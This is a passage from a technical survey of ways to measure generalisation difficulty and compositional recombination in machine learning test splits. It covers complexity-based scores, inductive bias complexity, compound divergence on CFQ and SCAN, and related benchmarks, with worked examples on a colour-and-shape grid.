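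Researchers could agree on a single language with as little built in as possible. Gurevich accepts that this would work in principle, but points out that no program can compute K, or even approximate it to within a fixed number of bits. Compressing data gives only an upper limit on its complexity, because a shorter program might exist. A researcher can therefore show that a task is simple, but never that it is complex.

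### Chollet's generalisation difficulty

The complexity of a rule says nothing about how much of the rule the training data already reveal. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, defined a task's difficulty from the complexity of an acceptable policy for it, and this corresponds to the sense in which a task is hard in itself. François Chollet, an AI researcher, added the training data in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. His generalisation difficulty is a ratio:

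GD = K(Sol | TrainSol) / K(Sol).

Sol is the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the test, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does best on the training tasks. The ratio is the share of Sol that is still missing given TrainSol. It is close to 0 if TrainSol also solves the test and 1 if TrainSol doesn't help at all.

Suppose the shortest program for the grid's six training cells names colour and shape separately and takes 200 bits. The same program solves the diagonal, so turning the training solution into a test solution takes only an instruction to reuse it, perhaps 2 bits, and GD is 2/200, or 0.01. If people call red squares "rubies", the training solution stays the same, but the test solution needs an exception that takes another 50 bits, so GD rises to 50/250, or 0.2.

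By this measure, the ordinary diagonal is about as easy as a shifted test can be, although the ResNet-50 trained from scratch on a similar grid of coloured digits did worse than guessing. The easy rating is consistent with Chollet's definition, which is based on how far the shortest solution to the training tasks is from a solution to the test. But that definition in effect assumes an ideal learner that always finds the shortest program, and real networks don't.

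The choice of language also does more damage to a ratio than to a length. Gurevich considers a task with a numerator of 1 bit and a denominator of 100 bits, so that GD is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1. A much smaller change can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose a new language differs from the old one only in that every program must begin with the same 1,000-bit header:

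| | Missing part | Full solution | GD | GD with the header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 bits | 100 bits | 0.10 | 1,010/1,100 = 0.92 |
| Task B | 700 bits | 1,000 bits | 0.70 | 1,700/2,000 = 0.85 |

Task B is seven times as difficult as task A in the first language but easier than task A in the second. Gurevich concludes that the formula is better treated as motivation than taken literally.

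*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) presents a computable version. Solutions in its system are programs drawn as graphs, in which each node does one job, such as opening a web page or saving a file. A task's generalisation difficulty depends on how much its reference program differs from the most similar programs in the training set, and is zero if the training set already contains the task. This avoids the search for a shortest program, but the distance depends on which jobs have their own node. Adding a node that does the work of five others would bring some programs closer together without changing the tasks. Two quite different programs can also do the same thing, and the system's restrictions on how programs are written only reduce this problem.

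### Tests more complex than the training data

A different use of program length is to define a kind of shift instead of an amount of difficulty. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, call a test example "Complexity Out-of-Distribution" if it is more complex than everything in the training set. They have two versions. The representational version concerns the input, and the computational version concerns the step from input x to answer y:

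K(x_test) > max K(x_train)

K(y_test | x_test) > max K(y_train | x_train).

For the first, a model might train on pictures of single objects and then be tested on a picture of a crowded table. For the second, it might learn from short Roman numerals such as IV and then have to convert LXXXIX. Since K is uncomputable, Samiei and colleagues suggest instead counting the objects and relations in a picture, or the steps in a solution. They illustrate this with two problems from the mathematics set GSM8K, one with two operations and one with eight.

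The definitions separate complexity from length, since a long row of identical letters is simple and a short logic puzzle may take many steps. They also separate complexity from recombination. The diagonal of the grid is not out-of-distribution in this sense, because a red square is no more complex than a red triangle.

The formal definition of the computational version doesn't match the idea of counting steps. One short program can convert Roman numerals of any length, so K(y|x) never exceeds the length of that program, even though longer numerals take more steps. The same is true of multiplication and any other task with one general method. The step count is therefore a different quantity from K(y|x), not an approximation of it, and it depends on what one counts as a step.

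The definition also relies on a maximum, so adding a single eight-step problem to a training set of a million two-step problems means that an eight-step test problem no longer counts as out-of-distribution. Yet that one example would hardly change what most learners learn. And since the definition gives a yes or no, it can't rank two tests that both pass it.

Program length can also measure how compositional a representation is. In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) score a representation Z, such as a network's activations for many pictures, by K(Z)/K(Z|W), where W is the set of discrete, part-based descriptions that compresses Z best. If the shortest program that produces Z takes 1,000 bits, but only 250 when given W, the score is 4. A high score means that a simple function of familiar parts can produce a rich representation.

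Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) measure how much information is needed to describe the best model of a whole, given the best models of its parts. Two unrelated computer programs joined together score about zero. The score is higher if the same long block of code occurs once in each, because turning the block into a function shortens the code only when the programs are joined. This measure is close to the numerator of Chollet's ratio, with models of data in place of solutions to tasks. But neither measures how hard a split will be, because both describe structure in an object or a representation rather than what a training set leaves undetermined.

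### Counting the hypotheses that generalise

Instead of measuring the length of a solution, one can ask how rare it is among the hypotheses that fit the training data. Boopathy and colleagues did this in 2023, and their measure is the most developed attempt at a difficulty score that doesn't refer to a model. Let p be the test distribution, q the training distribution, and e(θ, p) the error of a hypothesis θ on the test distribution. If ε is the largest test error one will accept, the inductive bias complexity of a task is

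I = −log P( e(θ, p) ≤ ε given that e(θ, q) = 0 ).

The measure is based on the probability that a hypothesis drawn at random from all those that fit the training data perfectly will also do well on the test. The lower this probability, the more information a designer must supply as inductive bias.

Only one of the 729 ways to fill the grid's three empty cells is right, so the complexity is log₂ 729, or about 9.5 bits. If getting two of the three cells right is enough, 25 fillings qualify and the complexity falls to about 4.9 bits. If training also covers one of the three cells, 81 fillings remain for the other two, and the complexity of getting both right is about 6.3 bits.

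But these numbers assume that all 729 fillings are possible hypotheses. If no name can apply to two cells, the three unused names can fill the three empty cells in 6 ways, so the complexity is 2.6 bits. If hypotheses must name colour and shape separately, only one fits the training data, and the complexity is 0. This definition still depends on a learner, because the set of hypotheses and their probabilities act as its inductive bias.

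For real tasks, nobody can list the hypotheses, so Boopathy and colleagues derive an upper bound. It uses the Wasserstein distance W(p, q), the smallest average distance the training points must move to turn their distribution into the test distribution. If every test point is a training point shifted by 3 units in the same direction, W is 3.

Let θ* be the true hypothesis and d(θ, θ*) the distance of another hypothesis from it. Suppose θ makes no error on a training input. Under some smoothness assumptions, its error on a test input is then at most L times the distance between the two inputs times d(θ, θ*), where L measures how sensitive the model and the loss are to small changes. Averaging over the cheapest way to move the points gives

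e(θ, p) ≤ L · d(θ, θ*) · W(p, q).

Every hypothesis that fits the training data and lies within ε/(L·W) of the truth therefore has a test error of at most ε. Hypotheses farther away might generalise too, so the probability of landing inside this radius is a lower bound on the probability of generalising, and its negative logarithm is an upper bound on I.

To quantify this, Boopathy and colleagues need the number of dimensions in the space of hypotheses that fit the training data. They treat each of d classes as a sphere of m dimensions and each hypothesis as a sum of waves on these spheres, with no wave above a certain frequency. The number of waves, E, grows roughly as the frequency limit to the power of m. A hypothesis has d outputs on each of the d spheres, and each output has two coefficients per wave, so it takes 2d²E numbers to specify a hypothesis. Each of the n training examples fixes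 d of these numbers, which leaves 2d²E − nd dimensions.

They then approximate the fitting hypotheses as a disk with that many dimensions and a radius of bd, where b is the largest output a hypothesis can give. In N dimensions, the share of a disk that lies within a smaller radius is the ratio of the two radii to the power of N. The result is

I ≈ (2d²E − nd) · log( b·d·L·W / ε ).

This formula shows what drives the score. W appears only inside the logarithm, so doubling the distance between training and test data adds (2d²E − nd) log 2, which is one bit for each free dimension. Adding a dimension to the input multiplies E, and with it the whole score. Take two classes, 100 training examples, waves of up to the tenth order, and a ratio of 1,024 between the two radii, which makes the logarithm 10 bits:

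| Input dimensions (m) | Waves (E) | Free dimensions | Score in bits | Score with W doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 768 | 7,680 | 8,448 |
| 3 | 506 | 3,848 | 38,480 | 42,328 |
| 4 | 1,716 | 13,528 | 135,280 | 148,808 |

Doubling W raises the score by 10%, while adding one input dimension multiplies it by 3.5 to 5. W would have to grow about a trillionfold for the two-dimensional task to score as high as the unshifted three-dimensional one. The formula therefore ranks different tasks mostly by the dimension of their inputs.

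### What the published scores measure

The 2023 paper estimates that the handwritten digits of MNIST need about 10¹⁶ bits, CIFAR-10 about 10³², and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs, about 10⁴¹ (an appendix gives 10⁴³ in one place). Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets, needs about 10¹⁴⁵ bits. In the version used, a model sees one example each of 20 letters and must then classify new ones. Boopathy and colleagues count all 20 pictures as a single input, so the input's dimension is far higher than that of a single photograph.

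The paper presents this as a counter-intuitive finding, and recommends tasks with many dimensions of variation to make benchmarks harder. But good models of the time did not do worse on Omniglot than on ImageNet. The paper sets its target error rates at the level of typical well-performing models, which is 1% for Omniglot and 10% for ImageNet. Designers may already have put the necessary bias into the Omniglot models, but the score still doesn't predict which benchmark a model is likely to fail.

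None of these scores measures a distribution shift. The estimates assume that the training examples are a random sample from the test distribution, so W reflects only the gaps between the sampled points. W shrinks in proportion to n to the power of −1/m. For ImageNet, with an estimated 48 dimensions, doubling the training data reduces W by about 1.4%. Boopathy and colleagues note that one could use a different value of W for a shifted test, which the theorem allows, but they report no example.

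The frequency limit matters far more than W. It depends on δ, the smallest difference between inputs that a hypothesis can respond to. For the image sets, Boopathy and colleagues set δ to the smallest distance between two images from different classes, estimated statistically if the dataset is large. A few near-identical images with different labels could therefore change the score greatly. For the control tasks, in which a program steers a simulated body, they simply chose a δ of 0.001.

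Because the number of waves grows so fast, halving δ multiplies the score by roughly 2ᵐ, which is about 16,000 for MNIST and over 10¹⁴ for ImageNet. The choice of δ can therefore change how tasks rank. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, scores about 10³¹ bits, a thirtieth of the score for CIFAR-10. By the same scaling, reducing SVHN's δ from 1.6 to about 1.3 would put it above CIFAR-10.

The labels hardly affect the score. Boopathy and colleagues calculated it for a version of ImageNet in which the right output is always zero, and for another in which it is a random function. Both came to 3.55 × 10⁴¹ bits, the same as the real ImageNet. This happens for the same reason that all 729 tasks on the grid were equally hard. If every hypothesis has the same probability, a simple one is as difficult to single out as any other. The all-zero task's score also depends on how the frequency limit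 is set. They point out that their usual method of setting it would give a score of 0, because no difference between inputs matters for that task.

In a similar calculation, each input consists of two MNIST digits and the model has to name both. The score is between 1 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ bits, about ten billion times the score for one digit. A learner that handled the two halves separately would need little more than it needs for one. Boopathy and colleagues explain that most of the extra bits encode the fact that the input splits into two independent parts, and suggest that networks may supply so much inductive bias by making such splits. On this account, the difficulty of a compositional task comes mostly from not knowing that it is compositional, and learners can differ in whether they know this.

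The main evidence that the scores are right is that they rank tasks in the expected order. MNIST scores below CIFAR-10, which scores below ImageNet, and control tasks score as harder when the program sees only noisy measurements. These are sensible checks, but the estimated dimension of the input alone would put the image datasets in the same order, at 14 for MNIST, 27 for CIFAR-10 and 48 for ImageNet. Boopathy and colleagues say the measure is meant to capture general trends, not to be quantitatively precise.

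### Other sets of hypotheses

A follow-up, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, made the choice of hypotheses explicit and replaced the bound with an estimate. The method draws many hypotheses that fit the training data, measures their test errors, fits a curve to these errors, and reads off how rarely an error would be as low as the target. The team did this with smooth functions from a standard kernel method, and with fully connected networks that they trained from scratch:

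| Task | 2023 bound (bits) | Kernel functions (bits) | Trained networks (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The pendulum task differs somewhat between the two papers, and the new Omniglot test has 5 letters to choose from instead of 20. The four tasks are in the same order in every column, which is the best evidence that such a ranking can stay the same when the hypotheses change. But the gaps between tasks vary widely. CIFAR-10 needs 4% more bits than MNIST with kernel functions, almost nine times as many with trained networks, and about 10¹⁶ times as many by the old bound. The larger estimates also depend on long extrapolation. A score of 2,568 bits means that the probability of drawing a good enough hypothesis is 2 to the power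 of −2,568, so no sample could contain one, and the score depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

Ranking four very different tasks is also an easy test, and the order of two closer ones does change. Both papers calculate how much inductive bias is needed to match the error rate of AlexNet, an early image network. The 2023 formula gives a higher figure for CIFAR-10 (2.7 × 10³² bits) than for SVHN (1.0 × 10³¹ bits). When the hypotheses are trained networks, the order reverses, with 0 bits for CIFAR-10 and 67.5 for SVHN. AlexNet's error rate differs between the two tasks, so they aren't compared at equal accuracy, but their order still depends on which hypotheses one starts from.

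The estimate from trained networks is probably the most useful of the three, because its hypotheses are the ones that training produces. It also depends the most on a learner, because an architecture and a training procedure define its hypotheses.

The 2023 formula avoids most of these problems when two splits come from the same dataset and have equally many training examples. The number of classes, the input dimension and the frequency limit are then the same, so the formula ranks the splits only by W, the distance between their training and test inputs. But distance between pictures is a poor measure of how hard recombination is. For example, one split of the coloured figures might hold out the diagonal, while another trains on all nine cells and darkens every test picture. Darkening changes every pixel, while turning a red triangle into a red square changes only those near the edge of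 the figure. The darkened test can easily have the larger W, even when a network handles dark pictures well and fails on the diagonal.

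## Measuring how far a split recombines familiar parts

Distance between pictures doesn't account for what they are made of. A recombination score can instead count the primitives and combinations in the training and test sets and compare the counts. Keysers, van Zee and colleagues did this in the 2020 paper that van Zee's post summarises, and called the result compound divergence.

*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) presents a systematic replacement for splits by length, pattern or held-out primitive. Researchers had split the SCAN dataset in many such ways. In SCAN, a model turns commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into sequences of actions. The paper notes that a single architecture's performance varied a lot between these splits.

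### How to calculate compound divergence

On this approach, a good split keeps the primitives about as common in the test set as in the training set, while making the combinations as different as possible. If the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", suitable test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". A failure on these test questions can't be due to an unfamiliar word.

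The first step is to count the primitives and combinations in the team's datasets. A program generates every example by applying rules, such as one that joins a verb to its object. Each rule is a primitive, and a connected group of rules within one example is a combination. Combinations overlap, so a plain count would include some of them twice. To correct for this, the method gives each combination a weight of roughly 1 minus the share of its occurrences that lie inside its most common larger combination. If that share is 60%, the weight is 0.4, and if the combination always occurs inside the larger one, the weight is 0. To keep the calculation manageable, the method considers only a large sample of the possible combinations and keeps those with the highest total weight.

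The next step compares the two sets of frequencies with the Chernoff coefficient. If pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set, then

C = Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α).

C is 1 if the two distributions are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common, and the divergence is 1 − C. For primitives, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike and penalises any difference in frequency. For combinations, α is 0.1, because Keysers and colleagues care more about whether a combination occurs in training at all than about whether it is equally common in both sets.

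A small example shows the effect of the exponent. Suppose there are two combinations, each making up half of the test set, and the second makes up 1% of the training set. The divergence is 0.13 with an exponent of 0.1, and 0.23 with an exponent of 0.5. If the second combination is removed from training altogether, the divergence rises to 0.46 with an exponent of 0.1, but only to 0.29 with an exponent of 0.5.

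Finally, an algorithm builds the split. It starts with empty training and test sets and adds one example at a time, always choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It occasionally removes an example, in case an early choice is keeping the split from reaching those targets. Because some choices are random, the same targets can produce many different splits.

On the grid of colours and shapes, the diagonal has the same mix of primitives as the six training cells but none of their combinations, so its primitive divergence is 0 and its compound divergence is 1. If the test covers all nine cells instead, the six familiar ones each have a share of 1/6 in training and 1/9 in the test, and

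C = 6 × (1/6)^0.1 × (1/9)^0.9 = (2/3)^0.9 ≈ 0.69,

which makes the compound divergence about 0.31. The score is close to the share of test combinations that are new, here one third. More generally, if a share s of the test combinations is familiar, and these keep the same proportions to each other as in training, the compound divergence is 1 − s^0.9.

### The CFQ experiment

Keysers and colleagues applied the method to Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of about 239,000 English questions that a program generated from 443 rules. A model has to translate each question into a query for the Freebase database. They made splits with compound divergences from 0 to about 0.7, the highest they could reach, and kept the primitive divergence at 0.02 or below. By the formula above, a compound divergence of 0.7 corresponds to a test set in which about a quarter of the combinations are familiar.

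They trained a recurrent network (LSTM) with attention, a Transformer and a Universal Transformer from scratch on about 96,000 questions, and separately on about 8,000 examples from SCAN. The table gives each architecture's accuracy on a random split and its mean accuracy over three splits with the highest divergence. The models were small by current standards, so the scores don't show what present systems can do.

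| | CFQ, random | CFQ, highest divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, highest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Between these extremes, accuracy on CFQ fell as compound divergence rose. The R² between accuracy and compound divergence was 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 between accuracy and the difference in length between training and test examples. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the negative correlation also holds for architectures designed specifically for compositional generalisation.

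One question that every model got wrong was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The training set had 1,432 questions with two verbs and 909 with two films, but none with both. The model's query left out the condition that the director had edited M1.

The correlation is good evidence that compound divergence tracks difficulty over its whole range, but it is much less informative about splits with similar scores. The three CFQ splits with the highest divergence scored 0.694, 0.713 and 0.704. Accuracy on the first was between 29% and 37%, depending on the architecture, and the means in the table imply that the other two averaged only about 10%. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) tested whether this difference arises because the formula treats combinations of every size alike, and rejected that explanation.

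Other differences between training and test data can also matter more than compound divergence. When the training set had only short queries and the test set only long ones, compound divergence was just 0.18, but accuracy was lower than expected at that level. In one SCAN split, the command "jump" occurs only on its own in training and only with other words in the test. All three architectures did very badly on this split. Its primitive divergence is 0.08, four times the limit for the main splits, so the failure may have as much to do with a rare primitive as with new combinations.

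Two datasets with the same divergence score can also differ in difficulty. At a divergence of about 0.2, models could still get close to 100% on SCAN but not on CFQ, which has over ten times as many rules. The score also doesn't reflect the amount of training data. A smaller training set with the same proportions has the same divergence, but accuracy was generally lower.

### Counting shared attributes

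Compound divergence is a kind of average over the test set. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worst-case score, the compositional similarity index, for data in which every example has the same number of labelled attributes, I. For each test example, one finds the training example that shares the most attribute values with it. The index, c, is the lowest number of shared values for any test example. It therefore runs in the opposite direction to the measure in the study of small image generators, which counted how many attributes have to change.

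Suppose each figure has a colour, a shape and a size, and the test includes a small red square. If training lacks only this combination, c is 2, because training still includes figures that share two of its attributes, such as a large red square. The value of c falls to 1 only if training also lacks all other red squares, small red figures and small squares. A network that treats "red square" as a single unit can succeed when c is 2, by adding the size, but not when c is 1.

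Splits with a lower c are harder. When c = 0, some test examples share no attribute value with any training example. Values from 1 to I − 1 require recombination, with 1 the hardest, and c = I means that every test combination also occurred in training.

Camposampiero and colleagues tested the ladder with over 5,000 training runs on six image datasets. They varied c while keeping the training set's size and number of combinations fixed. No model generalised properly at c = 0, nearly all were perfect at c = I, and accuracy mostly rose with c in between. On two of the datasets, most models scored about 100% whenever c was at least 2 but did poorly at c = 1. The other four datasets had no clear threshold. Most models were trained from scratch, and those pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse.

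The paper acknowledges that splits with the same c can still differ a lot. One can hold out a larger region of the attribute space, hold out more regions, or take a region from the middle of a range of sizes instead of from its end, so that a model only has to interpolate. When a different procedure held out one pair of attributes at a time, removing 10% of the data from training instead of 40%, accuracy at c = 1 was 11.6 points higher on average.

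### New sequences that are not new functions

A test can combine familiar operations in a new order without requiring the model to compute a new function. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained models to apply several operations in a row to strings of letters. Sorting the letters and then picking the most frequent one gives the same result as picking it first and then sorting, because sorting a single letter does nothing. A model trained on only one order has therefore already learned the function from input to output that the other order computes. Pruthi and colleagues call such sequences composition equivalent and measure what share of the test sequences has an equivalent in the training set.

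Small transformers trained from scratch to give the final answer directly had about 0% accuracy when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and about 80% when all of them did. A fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In another dataset, each operation replaced letters according to a random table, so no two sequences were equivalent. On this dataset, models trained to give the answer directly scored exactly 0% on unseen sequences of every length from two to six operations. Models that also saw the intermediate results during training were nearly perfect on sequences of the same lengths.

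Compound divergence is based on how examples are built, so it doesn't account for different ways of building an example that do the same thing. But the share of equivalent sequences depends on the threshold for equivalence. In the main experiments, two sequences count as equivalent if they give the same output for at least 1% of random inputs. With that threshold, models scored 4% on a split with no shared equivalents. With a 95% threshold, they scored 84% on a split that had no shared equivalents under this stricter definition, because many near-equivalents no longer counted.

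Pruthi and colleagues also measure module coverage, meaning how well the training set covers the positions and neighbours that each operation has in the test. Both of their measures use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ).

The position-wise version compares how often each operation comes first, second and so on in the training and test sequences, then averages over positions. The pairwise version compares how often each operation directly follows each of the others. If sorting comes first in 90% of training sequences and 50% of test sequences, and picking a letter comes first in the rest, the divergence at that position is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

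Accuracy fell steadily as the position-wise divergence increased, both for direct models and for those trained on intermediate results. In the string-editing tasks, part of the fall occurred because the strongest shifts also reduced the number of distinct sequences from 360 to 50. After the team corrected for this, the effect of position was smaller but still clear.

### A bound for robot instructions

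Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, derive an upper limit on how much worse a robot's policy can do on new instructions. An instruction l has several parts, such as an object to pick up, a container to put it in and a button to press afterwards. Let lᵢ be any one part and r the others, z the situation the robot is in, a its action, and M the largest possible loss. With p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution, the difference in average loss is at most M × (A + B + C), where

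A = ‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖

B = the average over lᵢ of ‖q(r | lᵢ) − p(r | lᵢ)‖

C = the average over l of ‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖.

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and the averages use training frequencies. A is zero if each value of the chosen part is as common in the test as in training. B is zero if each value appears with the same partners, in the same proportions, as in training. C is zero if each full instruction leads to the same situations and actions, in the same proportions, as in training. The proof replaces q with p in one factor at a time, and each replacement changes the average loss by at most M times the difference.

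In the grid, with colour as the chosen part, A is 0. Red appears in training with circles half the time and triangles half the time, but in the diagonal test cells it appears only with squares, so B is 2, its highest possible value. If the test instead covers all nine cells, B is 2/3.

Wang and colleagues tested their ideas on a simulated robot with four objects, four containers and four buttons, which makes 64 possible instructions. They trained the policy from scratch, apart from a ready-made image encoder. One training set had four instructions, which together used every object, container and button once. The success rate on the other instructions was 0.4%. Another training set had 16 instructions, chosen so that every pair (object and container, object and button, container and button) occurred exactly once. The success rate on the remaining 48 was 78.2%. Training on all 64 gave about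 the same overall success rate, 78.6%.

The bound doesn't explain this difference. If the test gives all 64 instructions equal weight, B is 1.875 for the set of four and 1.5 for the set of 16. If the test contains only held-out instructions, B is 2 for both sets. But no loss is higher than M, so the difference in average loss can't be either, and the bound adds information only when the three terms sum to less than 1.

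A simpler measure did better, which was to count how many of the three pairs in a three-part instruction had occurred in training. For a given number of training instructions, success on a held-out instruction generally rose with this count. Seeing every pair isn't always necessary, though, since in a simpler task with only an object and a container, performance levelled off at around 8 of the 16 pairs.

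The robot trained on four instructions could already carry out the individual steps. After it was fine-tuned on one demonstration of each of the 64 instructions, its success on the other 60 rose from 0.4% to 54.7%, though these were no longer new to it. A policy trained from scratch on the same demonstrations did much worse. The original failure therefore resembles the one that the compositionality gap measures.

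### Could one of these replace the compositionality gap?

Keeping primitive divergence low when measuring compound divergence has the same purpose as checking the sub-questions when measuring the compositionality gap. Both are meant to rule out a missing part as the cause of failure. But low primitive divergence only shows that the parts were in the training data, while a correct answer to a sub-question shows that the model can use that part, at least on its own. If three nearly identical reds replaced red, green and blue, the diagonal would still have a primitive divergence of 0 and a compound divergence of 1, even if the model could hardly tell the colours apart.

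To stand in for the gap, the scores would also have to predict how often recombination fails. Yet they can be identical for two splits that give a learner very different chances. Suppose that training covers only three cells of the grid: the red circle, the green triangle and the blue square. Every colour now comes with a single shape, so a learner that looks only at colour can get every training example right. Here are the scores for this split and for the two with six training cells:

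| | Six cells, test on diagonal | Six cells, test on all nine | Three cells, test on diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compound divergence | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Fewest shared values (c) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise divergence | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Second term of the robot bound (B) | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |

No score separates the first column from the last. Each value has two training combinations with six cells, but only one with three. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh needed two for their proof that additive representations generalise. The pairwise divergence can't separate any of the columns, because it divides by a training frequency of zero.

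Which of two splits is harder can also depend on the learner. Camposampiero and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and a design with a separate network for each attribute on the same held-out combinations. ResNet-18 scored 11% on I-RAVEN, a dataset of abstract puzzle figures, and 34% on Cars3D, a set of car images. The separate networks scored 76% on I-RAVEN and 47% on Cars3D. A measure computed only from the data gives each split one number, so it can match one of these orders but not both.

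Compound divergence is well supported for a more modest use, within one dataset and with similar learners. Researchers can use it to increase the amount of recombination while keeping each primitive almost equally common in the training and test sets, and accuracy falls roughly in step.

### How the choice of parts changes the score

Even this use requires deciding what counts as a part. This was easy for CFQ because the team wrote the rules and recorded which ones produced each question. Ordinary text and video have no such record, so other researchers have applied the same formula to different kinds of parts. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) uses questions written by people and takes the parts from the formal query alone, with "longest" and "river" as primitives and "longest(river)" as a combination. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal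 Models* (2024) uses 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes as the primitives for kitchen videos.

*On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) counts only grammatical links between two words, mainly because larger combinations would have required too much computation. To save memory, it also leaves out the most common and the rarest words, and the effect on the results is unknown.

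Such choices can reverse the order of two splits. Take figures with two colours (red, blue), two shapes (circle, square) and two sizes (small, large), which makes eight kinds:

- Split X trains on red circles and blue squares of both sizes, and tests on all eight kinds.
- Split Y trains on the small red circle, the large red square, the large blue circle and the small blue square, and tests on the other four kinds.

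The primitive divergence is 0 in both. Their compound divergence depends on whether one counts pairs of attributes or all three attributes together:

| | Pairs only | Triples only | Three kinds of pair and the triple, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split X | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Split Y | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

In split Y, every pair is equally common in training and in the test, but every triple in the test is new. Split X has new pairs of colour and shape, but half of its triples are familiar. X is the harder split if one counts only pairs, but Y is harder if one counts only triples. If one counts both, Y is harder when triples have more than about 22% of the total weight. The similarity index gives both splits a score of 2.

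The robot's 16 instructions were a larger version of split Y, with every pair seen and every test triple new. The robot's success on them suggests that pairs were the better choice for that task. But the pairs that matter depend on what the task requires. In another experiment, the robot had to put two objects into different containers. The instructions didn't mention the first container, so to choose it, the robot had to know which container the second object would need. With the number of training instructions held fixed, success on new instructions rose as training covered more pairs of the first object and the second container. A count of only the pairs within each step would leave these pairs out.

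CFQ shows how large the effect can be on real splits. Keysers and colleagues put all questions with the same query pattern on the same side of one split, so none of the test patterns occurred in training. By that count, everything in the test was new, but the split's compound divergence was only 0.008, because the smaller combinations inside the patterns were almost equally common on both sides.

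Whether a test has a new primitive can depend on how the examples are described. If training covers red, green and blue figures of every shape and the test covers yellow ones, yellow is a new primitive and the primitive divergence is 0.5. But a screen makes yellow by turning on its red and green lights, so each colour can also be described by which of the red, green and blue lights are on or off. If the primitives are these light states and the shapes, every primitive in the test is familiar, yellow is a new combination of them, and the divergence falls to 0.26.

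*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measures recombination without a grammar, in tests of models that predict how a scene will change after an action. It first checks that each factor in the test, such as the robot's position, stays within the range of the training data. It then estimates how densely the training data cover each full combination of action, robot state and object state, and reports the share of test combinations above a low density threshold. This method needs no rules or discrete parts, but someone still has to choose the factors, the scale and the threshold.

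Computing any of these scores also requires the whole training set. For a model pretrained on web data, researchers can usually count combinations only in the data they add afterwards, and a combination that is new there may have been common in the pretraining data. Pruthi and colleagues faced this problem when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other implementations of the tested functions, and barely rose otherwise. They had to assume that pretraining hadn't already taught the model the task, and their only evidence for this was the model's performance before fine-tuning, which is indirect.

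## Predicting which individual test items are hard

Compound divergence and accuracy each give one score for a whole split. A model that scores 50% on a split might have an even chance on every item, or it might always get half the items right and the other half wrong. In the second case, the average doesn't describe any of the items. Anyone who wants to know where a system will fail, or which examples to add to its training set, has to look at individual items.

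Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, tried to predict whether models would succeed on each test item from the item and the training set alone. The task was semantic parsing, translating a sentence into a program, as in CFQ. They used COVR (computer-generated questions and statements about animals in pictures), Schema2QA (computer-generated questions about people), ATIS (people's questions about flights) and Overnight (one version with generated sentences and another with human paraphrases). They split each dataset so that every symbol in the test programs appeared in training, but no complete test program did. Models do well on random splits of these datasets, so most errors on the new splits should come from difficulty recombining familiar symbols.

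### Where four models agree

Bogin and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and BART, which are pretrained Transformers, on every split. They then counted how often all four models got an item right or all four got it wrong:

| | Accuracy of the four models | All four agree | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVR | 85–88% | 82.5% | 57.1% |
| Overnight, generated | 59–62% | 86.8% | 15.8% |
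| Overnight, paraphrased | 24–28% | 76.9% | 29.3% |
| Schema2QA | 78–88% | 75.3% | 47.0% |
| ATIS | 76–79% | 85.6% | 36.7% |

The chance rate assumes that each model gets a random selection of items right. On COVR, all four would then be right on 0.882 × 0.878 × 0.863 × 0.854 of the items, or about 57%, and would almost never all be wrong. The paper also reports that at least three of the four models agreed on 93% to 96% of items, but this is less impressive because the same calculation for COVR gives about 92% by chance, against 94.5% in the experiment.

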